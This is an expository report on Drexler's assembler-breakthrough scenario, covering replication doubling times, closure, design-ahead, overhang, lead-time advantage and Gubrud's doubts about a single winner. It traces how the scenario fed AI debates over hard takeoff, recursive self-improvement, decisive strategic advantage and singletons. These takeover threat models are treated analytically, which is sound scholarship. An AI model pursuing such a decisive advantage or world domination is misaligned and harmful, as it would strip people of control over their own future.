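# Assembler breakthrough scenarios and the origins of hard takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

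## What an assembler was and why the first one was expected to matter

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine, far smaller than a living cell, that would follow a program to build objects by pressing reactive molecules into place one after another. It could also build more assemblers. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, worked out the idea between 1981 and 1992. Manufacturing with assemblers is called molecular nanotechnology, to distinguish it from the coatings, fine particles and tiny transistors that most nanotechnologists work on. As of December 2026, nobody has built such an assembler.

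Drexler also thought that whoever built the first assembler would probably gain an overwhelming military advantage for a time, and might use it to stop anyone else from catching up. Since the 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence have made much the same argument, with self-improving software in place of a self-copying machine. Some of the same people took part in both discussions, so some borrowing is likely. But similar arguments can also arise independently, and a step that holds for one technology may fail for the other.

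### From proteins to programmable machines

The first published version, *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981), takes up four pages in a scientific journal and contrasts two ways of making small things. Chip makers work downwards, etching or depositing ever finer patterns on a large piece of material. They handle atoms in bulk, and when the parts get small enough, the graininess of matter shows up as defects. Living cells work upwards, from molecules to larger structures, and every copy of a given protein has its atoms in the same arrangement. Drexler proposed starting with the cell's tools and building from there.

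The path had three stages. Engineers would first learn to design new proteins. Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein folds, but Drexler pointed out that an engineer needs only some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, 10⁶⁰⁰ usable designs would remain.

Next, engineers would use proteins as machine parts. Cells already contain rough counterparts of most workshop equipment: collagen serves as cable, the motor of a bacterium's flagellum turns a shaft, and the genetic system stores and reads programs. Engineers could use such parts to make devices that grip a molecule, position it, apply force to it and check the result.

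Protein machines have to work in water at moderate temperatures, so the last stage was to have them build a second generation of machines out of stiff, densely bonded material. These could work in near-vacuum, or in great heat or cold, using mechanical arms to force molecular fragments together.

Drexler's 1981 paper does not use the word "assembler" and discusses consequences only briefly. He noted that molecular production, including the making of "additional production equipment", could be fully automatic, so that labour costs would approach zero. He also wrote, in a single sentence, that people concerned with humanity's long-range future must concern themselves with the opportunities and dangers. He named the machine in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, and devoted whole chapters to the dangers.

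### What the machine would do

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the fullest survey of the designs, compares the assembler to an industrial robot. A computer directs an arm, which picks up a tool loaded with a few atoms and presses the tip against a chosen spot on the workpiece, where a chemical reaction transfers the atoms. The arm then discards the spent tool, takes a fresh one and moves along by a few atom-widths. Freitas and Merkle quote a popular account from 1991 in which Drexler likened each tool to a "single-shot stapler or rivet gun" and put the speed of one arm at about a million operations per second.

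Heat makes everything at this scale shake, so a floppy arm would miss its target. Drexler therefore designed a short, thick arm whose tip would stray by much less than the distance between two atoms.

Drexler's method of making molecules is called mechanosynthesis. In an ordinary flask, the reactants drift about and react when two molecules collide at the right angle with enough energy. The chemist controls the mixture and the temperature but does not steer any single molecule. An assembler would control which bond forms by positioning the tool. It could also push, supplying by force the energy that a reaction in solution has to get from heat.

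The closest thing in nature to an assembler is the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA and adds amino acids one at a time in the order the strand specifies. It is small and programmable, and it makes proteins for new ribosomes. But it forms only one kind of link, the peptide bond, producing a chain that must then fold by itself. An assembler, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, would control the position and orientation of every piece in three dimensions, and could make several kinds of bond by changing tool tips. These abilities were supposed to let it make computers, engines and weapons out of materials such as diamond.

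That breadth led to the phrase "universal assembler", which overstates what Drexler claimed. Freitas and Merkle found the phrase in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading, and nowhere in Drexler's main technical book. Drexler wrote that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". The military argument doesn't require universality, only a machine that can copy itself and make a good range of other useful things.

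### From the single assembler to the desktop factory

Drexler developed the engineering further in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). His advisor was Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who had also written the foreword to *Engines of Creation*. Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) begins with the physics, including chapters on thermal motion, placement errors, radiation damage and waste heat. It then covers bearings, gears, mechanical computers and, near the end, complete manufacturing systems.

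The robot arm in the book has about 4 million atoms, according to Freitas and Merkle, and is 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) long. They counted 49 parts in it, excluding the base. Drexler also sketched a minimal assembler with roughly 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which Freitas and Merkle report would fit into a cube about 100 nanometres on a side. Merkle later judged that the book made a persuasive case that assemblers are feasible, but offered several solutions to each design problem without choosing one.

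The book's main proposal was something else, a factory that would fit on a desk. Inside it, molecular machines would make tiny blocks, larger machines would join the blocks into bigger ones, and so on up. Drexler illustrated the principle with a car. If robots put a car together from a thousand pieces, smaller robots made each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and this went on downwards, ten levels would be enough to get from molecules to the car. (A thousand multiplied by itself ten times is 10³⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in a car.)

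The factory in *Nanosystems* would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of product in an hour. Freitas and Merkle note that it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components. Engineers use the word closure for the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply for itself, and the one-hour figure assumes complete closure for parts.

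Drexler (2006) came to prefer desktop factories, writing in a letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his first book, that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines" because desktop systems would be simpler and more efficient. He was replying in part to the popular image of "gray goo", swarms of runaway microscopic robots that consume the world. Gray goo is an accident, but the scenario in this report is a deliberate act by a government or other organisation. It makes little difference to that scenario whether the machines are microscopic robots or desktop factories, as long as they can quickly make more of themselves.

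Like the assembler, the factory exists only on paper. Its supporters call it "proposed" on the Nanofactory Collaboration's page *What is a Nanofactory?* Researchers who join molecules on surfaces one at a time also describe Drexler's machines as a "conceptual idea" in *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021). *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) uses the term for a system that makes one class of material and is nothing like a programmable machine tool. Nanotechnology has advanced more slowly since the 1980s than Drexler hoped.

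### The scenario in five steps

*Engines of Creation* has the whole scenario, though scattered over several chapters. Drexler called the arrival of the first working, replicating, programmable assembler the assembler breakthrough. The organisation that gets there first, presumably one under government control, he called the leading force. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. **A first assembler.** One group builds an assembler that works while its rivals still have none. The time until the nearest rival has one too is the group's lead time.
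2. **Rapid replication.** The assembler builds a copy of itself, both of them build copies, and the stock keeps doubling. A single microscopic machine becomes a large industry in much less time than it takes to build ordinary factories.
3. **Ready designs.** Engineers have already designed the products, on computers, before any tool existed that could make them. This practice is design-ahead. The finished designs form an overhang, a stock of unused resources that the breakthrough lets the group exploit at once.
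4. **Military superiority.** The group turns its new industry to weapons and defences, and a lead that would have meant little between two conventional armies becomes overwhelming.
5. **Suppression of rivals.** The group uses its strength, while it lasts, to keep others from building assemblers of their own. A temporary lead becomes a permanent one.

Each step depends on the ones before it. A long lead gives little advantage if replication is slow, or if replication is fast but nobody has designed anything to build. All five steps also assume that the leading force can carry them out with its own machines and materials and no longer needs to trade with the rest of the world. The following sections test the steps, first for assemblers and then for AI.

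Drexler presented the later steps as likely rather than certain. In *Engines of Creation*, he wrote that the leading force "seems likely to acquire a temporary but overwhelming military advantage". It would then "likely" prevent opponents from catching up, unless it felt sure of winning a race against other powers with assemblers. He also warned readers that the chapter on strategy left the firm ground of technological possibility for the softer ground of politics.

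### The Cold War, Foresight and the Extropians

Drexler was writing in 1986, as a citizen of what he called the cooperating democracies. He considered them, taken together, the leading force of the day, with the Soviet Union as their rival. He expected Soviet intelligence to discover any large Western programme and suspect that it was meant to produce a decisive weapon, in which case the Soviet leadership might attack while it still could. He wrote that a country could once fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but that with fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

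Drexler's scenario included AI from the start. He imagined automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than human engineers. A leading force that had them to itself for one year could put a million years' worth of engineering into its defences. Because Drexler had already discussed AI and assemblers together, later writers didn't have to bring the argument to AI from a wholly separate field.

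The scenario did not depend on the Soviet Union, which dissolved in 1991. *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book Drexler published that year with two co-authors, includes an imagined race between Japan, Europe and the United States, with Japan in front. In the chapter *Policy and Prospects*, military strategists in all the blocs play nanotechnology war games and come away shaken.

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare the world for the new technology. It became the main meeting place for people who took assemblers seriously. From 1995 it offered a prize for the first major components of an assembler, and it held conferences where speakers discussed the politics as well as the chemistry. The physicist Mark Gubrud, for example, warned in a paper archived by the institute that the balance of power would "shift dramatically and abruptly".

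The other meeting place was the Extropians' email list. The Extropians were a loose circle, formed in California around 1990, who hoped that technology would remove the limits on human lifespan and intelligence, and they regularly discussed nanotechnology. Three people who argued on the list in the 1990s later shaped the debate about AI. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the dangers of machines that outthink people. Robin Hanson, an economist, became the most persistent critic of the idea that one small project could overtake the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, defended that idea most insistently, and in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

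Much of the vocabulary of that debate has a counterpart in the assembler story. A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI that is too fast for others to respond to, usually put at minutes to days. In a *soft takeoff*, the same rise takes years or longer and many actors keep pace. The usual mechanism for a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's improvements to itself make it better at finding further improvements. The counterpart for assemblers is replication.

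The two remaining terms are Bostrom's. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a tyrant, an AI system or a democratic world government, so a singleton could be good or bad. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers persist and none can dominate the rest.

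## How one assembler was expected to become an arsenal

The first assembler would be too small to see and useless as a weapon. In Drexler's scenario, replication and design-ahead would turn it into an arsenal.

### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

In chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation*, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimated how long a machine would take to copy itself. The machine would need several robot arms of about a million atoms each, devices to read a tape of instructions, chemical processors, and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. These parts added up to less than 150 million atoms, which Drexler raised to a billion to leave room for error. At a million atoms per second, the machine would finish a copy in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to replicate in good conditions.

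If only the first machine did any building, ten hours would yield 36 copies. But each copy starts building too, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds. After a time *t*, the number of machines is

N = 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, or 36 doublings, and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion. In less than a day, Drexler wrote, the machines would weigh a ton.

A machine of a billion atoms, if nearly all of them are carbon, would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the 68 billion machines present after ten hours would together weigh only about a milligram. They would reach a ton after some 65 doublings, or 18 hours, and half of that ton would appear in the last quarter of an hour.

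The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Drexler supported his figure of a million operations per second by noting that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second, and that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm can move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. But carbonic anhydrase, one of his examples, repeats a single reaction on whatever molecules drift into it. An assembler would have to fetch different pieces, change tools and get nearly all of its billion placements right. At a thousand placements per second, each copy would take eleven and a half days, and the assemblers would take about two years to reach a ton. That would still be a remarkable way to build an industry, but rivals would have time to notice and perhaps build their own assemblers.

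The formula also assumes that each copy can start work as soon as it exists. Freitas and Merkle call such machines "birth-mature" and contrast them with the rabbits in Fibonacci's puzzle, which must wait one period before breeding. If each new assembler needed 1,000 seconds of testing before it made its first copy, ten hours would yield about 39 million machines instead of 68 billion.

Small replicators have an economic advantage over large ones, as Freitas and Merkle point out. Few investors would pay skilled people to run a seed factory by remote control for anything from two to twenty years while it did nothing but grow, and then take delivery of a plant that was nearly obsolete. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, they estimate, capacity could grow a millionfold in about two and a half days. (That is a cautious figure, since twenty uninterrupted doublings would take less than six hours.)

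### Where the doubling stops

No population follows the formula for long, because growth slows as soon as the machines run short of any resource they need. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, put the shortest plausible copying time for a microscopic replicator at about 100 seconds. At that rate, unchecked growth from one replicator would go through 360 doublings in ten hours and produce more machines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

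Energy is one such thing. Freitas assumed that turning raw material into replicators takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram, roughly twice what a kilogram of petrol releases when it burns. At that rate, Drexler's ton of machines would need 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station, to double in 1,000 seconds. Less than five hours later, after 17 more doublings, they would need more than the 12 trillion watts that humanity used in 1998, according to Freitas's book *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Four hours after that, they would need more than all the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

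Almost all of this energy ends up as heat. Removing 100 megawatts from a vat would take about 400 kilograms of water per second, entering at 20 °C and leaving at 80 °C. Power stations handle flows like that, but here the heat would come from a ton of machinery that could fit inside a large refrigerator. Replicators loose in the environment would have no cooling pipes, and Freitas lists the heat they could safely release as one of the limits on their growth.

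The machines also need material. Drexler's replicator floats in "a bottle of chemicals", and somebody has to make the chemicals. If a plant delivers one ton per hour, the machines' total mass can't grow by more than one ton per hour, however many there are, so exponential growth becomes linear once they use the whole supply.

Crowding can have a similar effect. Freitas and Zachary (1981), writing about a much larger self-copying factory, cite a geometrical argument that identical units packed side by side on a flat surface can double only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the units in the middle have no room to build, and growth becomes quadratic. Freitas and Zachary thought that a factory with good internal transport could avoid this. Machines also wear out, and Freitas and Merkle add that their owners may put them to other work once there are enough of them. Using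 assemblers to make missiles, for example, would slow the growth in their number.

These limits weaken the military scenario less than one might expect, because the leading force does not need to cover the planet. A large power station supplies about a gigawatt, which at Freitas's figure is enough to make ten kilograms of product per second, or about 860 tons per day. If Drexler's copying time is right, a group with one microscopic assembler, one such power station and enough chemicals to match could therefore reach industrial output within a day. After that, it could expand only as fast as it found more power and chemicals.

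Replicators in the open could use the air, soil and sunlight around them, but they would have to spread out, find the elements they need and survive whatever living things and people did to them. Freitas analysed one design for a solar-powered dust that builds itself out of air. *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, an email-list post, gives its copying time as 2,750 seconds, an estimate that accounts for the supply of both energy and gas. At that rate, one machine would double 13 times in ten hours, producing about 8,000 machines. The post also expresses doubt that such dust is possible at all, since most of the larger nanotechnology designs need some metals or other heavy atoms, which the machines could not get from air.

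Popular accounts soon left out the bottle of chemicals in which Drexler had imagined the replicator working. The home-computer magazine COMPUTE! (1987) said that the first replicator would build its offspring in about 15 minutes "using air or mud". Twenty years after his book came out, Drexler was still complaining about this misreading. He wrote that he had explained in the book why sensibly designed replicators would need specially prepared materials.

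### Closure and the lunar factory

A machine that needs prepared materials depends on whoever prepares them. Engineers had already studied this dependence for a much bigger machine. In the summer of 1980, a NASA team at the University of Santa Clara in California designed a factory that would land on the Moon and reproduce itself from lunar soil. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) published the design. The initial factory, or "seed", would weigh 100 tons. Its robots would melt soil into paving slabs, dig up more soil, extract the elements, cast and cut parts, and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The team provisionally assumed that the factory would take one year to copy itself.

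With simple doubling after a year of setting up, the factory would produce about 13 million tons per year by its eighteenth year. If all the existing units instead worked together on each new one, the new unit would come into use sooner, and output in the eighteenth year would be nearly 4 billion tons, which Freitas and Zachary compared to the world's annual industrial output.

To grow like this, the factory must make everything it contains. The NASA team called this problem closure and divided it into matter, energy and information. A factory might make all its own parts and still depend on the Earth for power, or for instructions from human operators. For parts, the team asked whether the factory could make every kind, enough of each, and fast enough. If a factory makes ball bearings at half the rate it needs them, the shortage limits how fast it can grow.

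If the factory can't make some part, the designers add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own, which the factory may also be unable to make. Freitas and Zachary noted that this process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. If the average is half a new part, the full parts list is twice as long as the original, and if it is 0.99, the list is a hundred times as long. The world's industry makes all of its own machines, so complete closure is possible at that scale, but nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

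For each chemical element, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for every kilogram of new factory. They divided the element's share of the factory by its share of the soil and by the efficiency of extraction, which they took to be 93%. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in their data, so a machine that is half iron needs only about four kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine to supply that iron. Copper makes up 14 parts per million, so a machine that is 0.1% copper needs about 75 kilograms. If the factory extracts everything it needs from the same soil, the total it must process is the amount required for the element that needs the most soil.

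The team did not know exactly what the factory would contain, so they tried three estimates:

| Assumed composition of the factory | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of factory at 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's estimate for the lunar factory itself | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average US consumption of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| Broader data on US consumption of materials, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

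In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil were enough for more than 90% closure. The last few percent cost far more than all the rest, so the team suggested that it might be cheaper to build 90–95% of the factory on the Moon and send the remainder from Earth. Space engineers called such imports "vitamin parts". They included microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Freitas and Merkle compare them to vitamin C, which most other vertebrates can make for themselves but humans cannot.

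For whoever pays for the launches, 99% closure is nearly as good as 100%. If C is the share of itself that the factory can make, each ton of imports is enough for 1/(1 − C) tons of new factory, or 25 tons at 96% closure and 100 tons at 99%. But with a fixed supply of imports, growth is only linear, no matter how fast the machines work. To keep doubling, the factory needs its imports to double too. A lunar factory with 99% closure would need one ton of parts from Earth for its first copy and, with simple doubling, about 65,000 tons in its eighteenth year. Whoever supplied the last 1% could also stop all growth by refusing to ship it. Yudkowsky later had to deal with partial self-replication in his own arguments about nanotechnology.

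Imports can still be a way to get started. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later lunar plan, begins with remotely operated equipment that can make only some of its own parts and works up to full closure over about 20 years. The plan requires as little as 12 tons of equipment from Earth. By the end, the industry has a mass of 156 tons and includes 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots with faster growth.

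Freitas and Merkle argue that an assembler would have an easier time. They compare it with microchip-making equipment, which weighs several tons, produces chips weighing a few ounces, and would need about 24 days to make its own weight in chips. The robot arm in *Nanosystems* could place as many atoms as it contains in roughly four seconds. The comparison overstates the arm's advantage, since the four seconds leave out its base, control system and power supply. But molecular machines do have the advantage of needing few elements.

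Assemblers could still run out of "vitamins", the supplies they need to copy themselves but cannot make. Freitas and Merkle designed an assembler with about 195 million carbon atoms, 9 million hydrogen atoms, 30 silicon atoms and 30 tin atoms. Carbon and hydrogen make up more than 99.9999% of its atoms, but it could not build a complete copy without the other 60. Those few atoms would be cheap to stockpile. Dependence on imported microchips, or on a chemical feedstock that only one company could make, would be a much more serious weakness.

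### Designing before building

Replication alone would give the leading force a huge stock of general-purpose machines but no designs for them to build. In ordinary industry, design and testing can take longer than production. Drexler's answer was design-ahead, which meant designing products before the assemblers needed to build them existed.

He thought this would be unusually easy for molecular products because atoms are standard parts. Any two carbon atoms of the same isotope are identical and form bonds of known length and strength, whereas steel has flaws and no two gears from a workshop are exactly alike. An engineer could therefore specify every atom in a bearing, and a correct computer model would describe every bearing built to that plan. Engineers could simulate thousands of designs and reject the bad ones decades before anyone could build the rest.

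The assembler would also do away with retooling. A car company that has designed a new car still has to build a production line for it. Drexler compared a molecular factory to a computer, which replaced the typewriter, the calculator and the photographer's darkroom because it can arrange bits in any pattern. The factory would do much the same with the building blocks of matter, so a new product would need only new instructions.

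A founder of Autodesk, which makes the AutoCAD drafting program, recalls in *Nanotechnology in Manufacturing* that he had looked for a way to make money from nanotechnology ever since he read *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had seen a demonstration of HyperChem, a program for modelling molecules, and thought its developer and Autodesk would be a good match. Chemists could use the software right away, whether or not assemblers ever arrived.

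Drexler's automated engineering systems, which would do a million years of work in one year, would greatly enlarge the stock of designs. At that speed, a decade of human design work would take about five minutes. The systems could add designs before the assembler breakthrough and continue afterwards, while the leading force was already building.

The millionfold figure is a speed of thought, though, and engineers also spend time waiting for test results. Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a project can't go any faster, and everything else goes *s* times faster, then

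overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If human engineers spend 1% of a project waiting for experiments, making the rest a million times faster speeds up the whole project only about 100 times. The leading force would then get a century of engineering in its year, which would still be a huge advantage. But to get even half of the million years, it would have to cut the waiting to about a millionth of the original project time.

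### Which designs still need experiments

How long the wait would be depends on how much engineers can settle by calculation. Drexler called his method exploratory engineering: working out what known physical law allows without predicting when anyone will do it. His favourite precedent was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who showed on paper that rockets could leave the Earth. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Robin Hanson admired *Nanosystems* as work of this kind and thought little in it was likely to be very wrong.

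But a sound argument that something is possible is far from a plan for building it. Tsiolkovsky published his main results in 1903, and the first satellite went up in 1957, after many rockets had exploded. Exploratory engineering also leaves wide margins, as Drexler did when he raised his estimate from 150 million atoms to a billion. Such margins help show that some design would work, but not which design to build.

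In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the calculations in *Nanosystems*. By Drexler's account, it looked at properties including error rates, speed of operation and energy efficiency, and concluded that these "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". It called for experiments. Drexler welcomed the report as a fair hearing after years of ridicule. But its conclusion is awkward for design-ahead, because error rates and operating speeds determine both the doubling time and whether a product works when it comes out of the factory.

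Chip designers simulate a whole circuit before anyone makes it, and they can trust the simulation because the factory has already made and measured transistors of the same kind. Before the assembler breakthrough, nobody would have measured a diamond bearing or a tool tip, so engineers would have to calculate how they behave from quantum mechanics. That is practical for a small part, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of atoms, and the robot arm alone has 4 million. For anything that large, engineers use approximations, which they normally check against experiments.

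Some products suit design-ahead much better than others. Engineers could finish the software and logic of a molecular computer without any molecular experiments. They could also design a cable or structural panel with so much spare strength that an error of 50% wouldn't matter. Wear over trillions of cycles is much harder to predict, and so are chemical reactions at a tool tip, where a small error in the calculated energy can change which bond is predicted to form. Medical devices and weapons are also harder to design ahead, because nobody can fully simulate the human body and enemies adapt.

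Drexler's side can fairly reply that molecular experiments could be fast too. A leading force with a working assembler could build a million versions of a bearing, run them all at once and keep the best. Wear that takes years to show in a car engine might show within minutes in a part that moves a million times per second. Most of the delay would then come from the assembler's first weeks of use, when engineers are still learning which of their approximations are wrong, and from large products such as aircraft, which need test flights.

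Designs made in advance also have to suit the tools that eventually arrive. Drexler and his colleagues mostly drew stiff machines made of diamond-like material. *Nanotechnology*, a web notebook begun in 1995 and last revised in July 2026, observes that molecular technology has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". Even people whom Drexler inspired ended up working with wetter, messier and more chemical systems. If the first programmable molecular factory works with proteins in water, a library of designs for diamond bearings will be of little use.

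### Overhang

Finished designs are only one example of an overhang, which builds up when one missing piece holds everything else back. Work on the other pieces continues without visible results until the missing piece arrives, and then all the results appear at once. In most industries, by contrast, tools and products improve together. A slightly better machine tool allows a slightly better engine, and competitors can anticipate both. Designs for an assembler could have been accumulating for decades, so the jump would be larger if the first assembler came late. Writers on AI later applied the same idea to computing power that goes unused until someone writes a better program.

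The size of the jump depends on whether the assembler is the only missing piece. If the leading force gets its assembler and then runs short of electricity, prepared chemicals or testing time, it can build its stock of designs only as fast as the scarcest resource allows. A library of ten thousand designs helps little in the first month if the engineers can debug only twenty of them.

An overhang doesn't automatically favour the leader, because designs in journals and commercial software are available to everybody, and a rival that builds its own assembler six months later can use them just as quickly. To gain more than six months, the leader would need secret designs, or would have to do something in that time that the rival could not undo. The overhang could still let the leader start production in the first week, when it might otherwise have spent the whole six months on design.

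## From a short lead to military dominance

A leading force with plenty of assemblers and a library of finished designs would still have to turn them into power over other states. Drexler explains how it could do so in one paragraph of chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*. He argues that assemblers would replicate fast enough to become abundant within days. An army could then use better materials to build lighter, stronger versions of weapons it already knows how to use. It could also build new weapons that engineers had designed while waiting for the breakthrough, including programmable germs. Drexler concludes that the first state to have assemblers could "rapidly create a decisive military force", if not overnight then faster than anyone had before. He makes the same claim for states with advanced AI, which would speed up both weapon design and the development of assemblers.

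With the output of one large power station, assemblers could make 860 tons per day, enough for fourteen 60-ton tanks. American factories built about 80 tanks per day in 1943, though those were lighter. With the output of a hundred such stations, equal to about a third of average American electricity generation in 1986, the leading force could make 86,000 tons per day, close to the weight of a large aircraft carrier.

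Copying existing weapons is harder than it sounds. A copy of a fighter aircraft with the same shape but a quarter of the weight would balance and respond to its controls differently, so it would need new software and test flights. Rifles, shells and armour plate would be easier to copy.

Even a huge, well-made arsenal is decisive only if the other side can't match it, survive an attack or hit back. Whether the leading force's "temporary but overwhelming" advantage would be overwhelming depends on how much it could accomplish before rivals had assemblers too.

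### What a week's lead is worth

Suppose two states start with the same number of assemblers, N₀, and their stocks double at the same rate, but one state starts earlier by a lead time L. With a doubling time of T, the leader has N₀ × 2^(t/T) machines at time *t* and the rival has N₀ × 2^((t − L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's ratio = 2^(L/T)

The ratio stays the same as long as both stocks keep doubling, and it depends only on how many doublings fit into the lead:

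| Lead time | Doubling every day | Doubling every 30 days | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 | 1.002 to 1 |
| 7 days | 128 to 1 | 1.18 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |
| 90 days | resources run out first | 8 to 1 | 1.19 to 1 |
| 1 year | resources run out first | about 4,600 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The leader needs a head start of about 3.3 doubling times to reach a ten-to-one advantage. That is more than three years if the machines double every year, but 55 minutes with Drexler's copying time of 1,000 seconds.

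But the formula covers only new machines, and at first these hardly matter. If both states start with a kilogram of assemblers that double daily, and the rival starts a week later, then after ten days the leader has about a ton and the rival has eight kilograms. Both amounts are tiny compared with the armies, ships and missiles the two states already have. The rival may also start with a larger stock. If it starts with 128 times as many assemblers as the leader did, it will have as many as the leader despite the week's delay.

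Resources limit how long the advantage lasts. Suppose each state has enough energy and raw material for a million tons of machines. Starting from a kilogram, the leader reaches that limit on day 30 and stops growing, while the rival keeps doubling and reaches it on day 37. The leader's advantage is 128 to 1 until day 30, then halves every day until it disappears. If a thousand tons is enough to matter in a war, the leader has that much from day 20, and it is at least ten times stronger than its rival until late on day 33. It therefore has about two weeks to use its advantage. After that, the balance depends on which state has more energy and material.

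The rival could also have better machines, perhaps because it has learned from the leader's mistakes. A rival that starts a week late catches up on day 14 if its stock doubles twice a day and the leader's doubles only once.

The leader also has to get its weapons to the fighting. If it needs ten days to move its forces across an ocean and the rival needs three to deploy at home, the leader loses its entire one-week lead. It would do better with weapons that travel quickly, or with small devices hidden in the rival's territory beforehand.

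Above all, a ratio is a poor measure of how much damage the weaker side can still do. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) recalled the magazine's view, stated just after the destruction of Hiroshima, that it was meaningless for the United States to always be able to make more atomic bombs than anyone else when "500 bombs would have as decisive an effect as 50,000". A leader with a hundred times as many weapons as its rival gains little security if the rival can still destroy the leader's cities.

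### Gubrud's case against a single winner

Mark Gubrud, the physicist who warned of abrupt shifts in the balance of power, accepted most of what Drexler had written about assemblers but doubted that one state would win. He set out his reasons in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a draft paper for a Foresight conference. He mainly criticized Pentagon planners, who had begun to write about "full spectrum dominance" after their easy victory over Iraq in 1991. Gubrud pointed out that Iraq had no allies and that its weapons had been a generation out of date. He thought people who imagine future weapons commonly assume only their own side will have them.

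In 1997 there was no race to build assemblers, because nobody was close. Gubrud expected one to start when an assembler seemed about five years' work away, with the United States, Japan and Europe in front and countries such as Russia, China, India and Israel joining in. He argued that the work could absorb as many teams of scientists as a government could find, and that the price of success would probably rise steeply the earlier a country wanted it. Even a few years' advantage would therefore be very expensive, and countries that could not afford a crash programme might not be far behind.

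By the lead-time formula, though, a few years is an enormous lead. Even if assemblers took 30 days to double, a one-year lead would give a 4,600-to-1 advantage. With a copying time of fifteen minutes, which Gubrud himself thought possible, two states would have to finish within an hour or so of each other to be roughly equal. Rising costs could hardly keep the gap that small, even if they might well limit it to a few years, so the cost argument does not rule out a single winner unless replication is slow.

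Gubrud had other reasons to doubt that a leading power would dominate. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology had become very refined, and even then he doubted that politicians would dare attack a large nuclear arsenal. He thought democratic leaders would probably also be unwilling to start an unprovoked war against a big country that had lost its nuclear weapons. While they hesitated, their potential targets would hurry to catch up. He therefore expected several powers to acquire assemblers at about the same time.

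He did take seriously the possibility that assemblers would defeat nuclear weapons. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, and produce small interceptors in almost any number. Sabotage devices the size of tiny insects could enter a country in peacetime and disable its missiles all at once. He wrote that an advanced power with these means could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 without suffering retaliation.

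But that assumes US forces stay as they were in 1997. A nuclear state that fell behind could build more warheads, hide them better and find new ways to deliver them. Gubrud estimated that China or India could build tens of thousands of warheads in about a decade using ordinary technology. The extra warheads would help only if the state started building them well before the breakthrough, since the leader's build-up might take only days.

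Gubrud thought that if several states had assemblers, the danger would be that one of them would strike first. An arsenal limited only by available matter and energy might take as little as a day to build. Each generation of replication by which a state fell behind would roughly halve its strength relative to its rival. Even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so every state would have a strong reason to start building early and in secret, and to attack before its opponent pulled ahead.

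Gubrud gave the oceans as one example. A missile submarine deters attack because it is hard to find, so an enemy can't be sure of destroying it in a first strike. He expected assembler-built sensors to make hiding impossible. The seas would fill with small machines from both sides, mixed at close range, and whichever side attacked everywhere at once would have the advantage. As the machines grew more numerous and the distances between them shrank, the time left to respond would approach zero. He thought the same would happen in orbit, only faster.

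This is in some tension with his argument against a single winner. If fear of nuclear retaliation would hold back a state that was far ahead, it should also hold back one that was only slightly ahead. Gubrud recognized the problem. He wrote that large nuclear arsenals "ought to serve as a sufficient deterrent" but was not sure that commanders would stay calm when their forces were exposed to instant attack. Commanders might also convince themselves that they could fight at sea or in space without provoking an attack on their cities.

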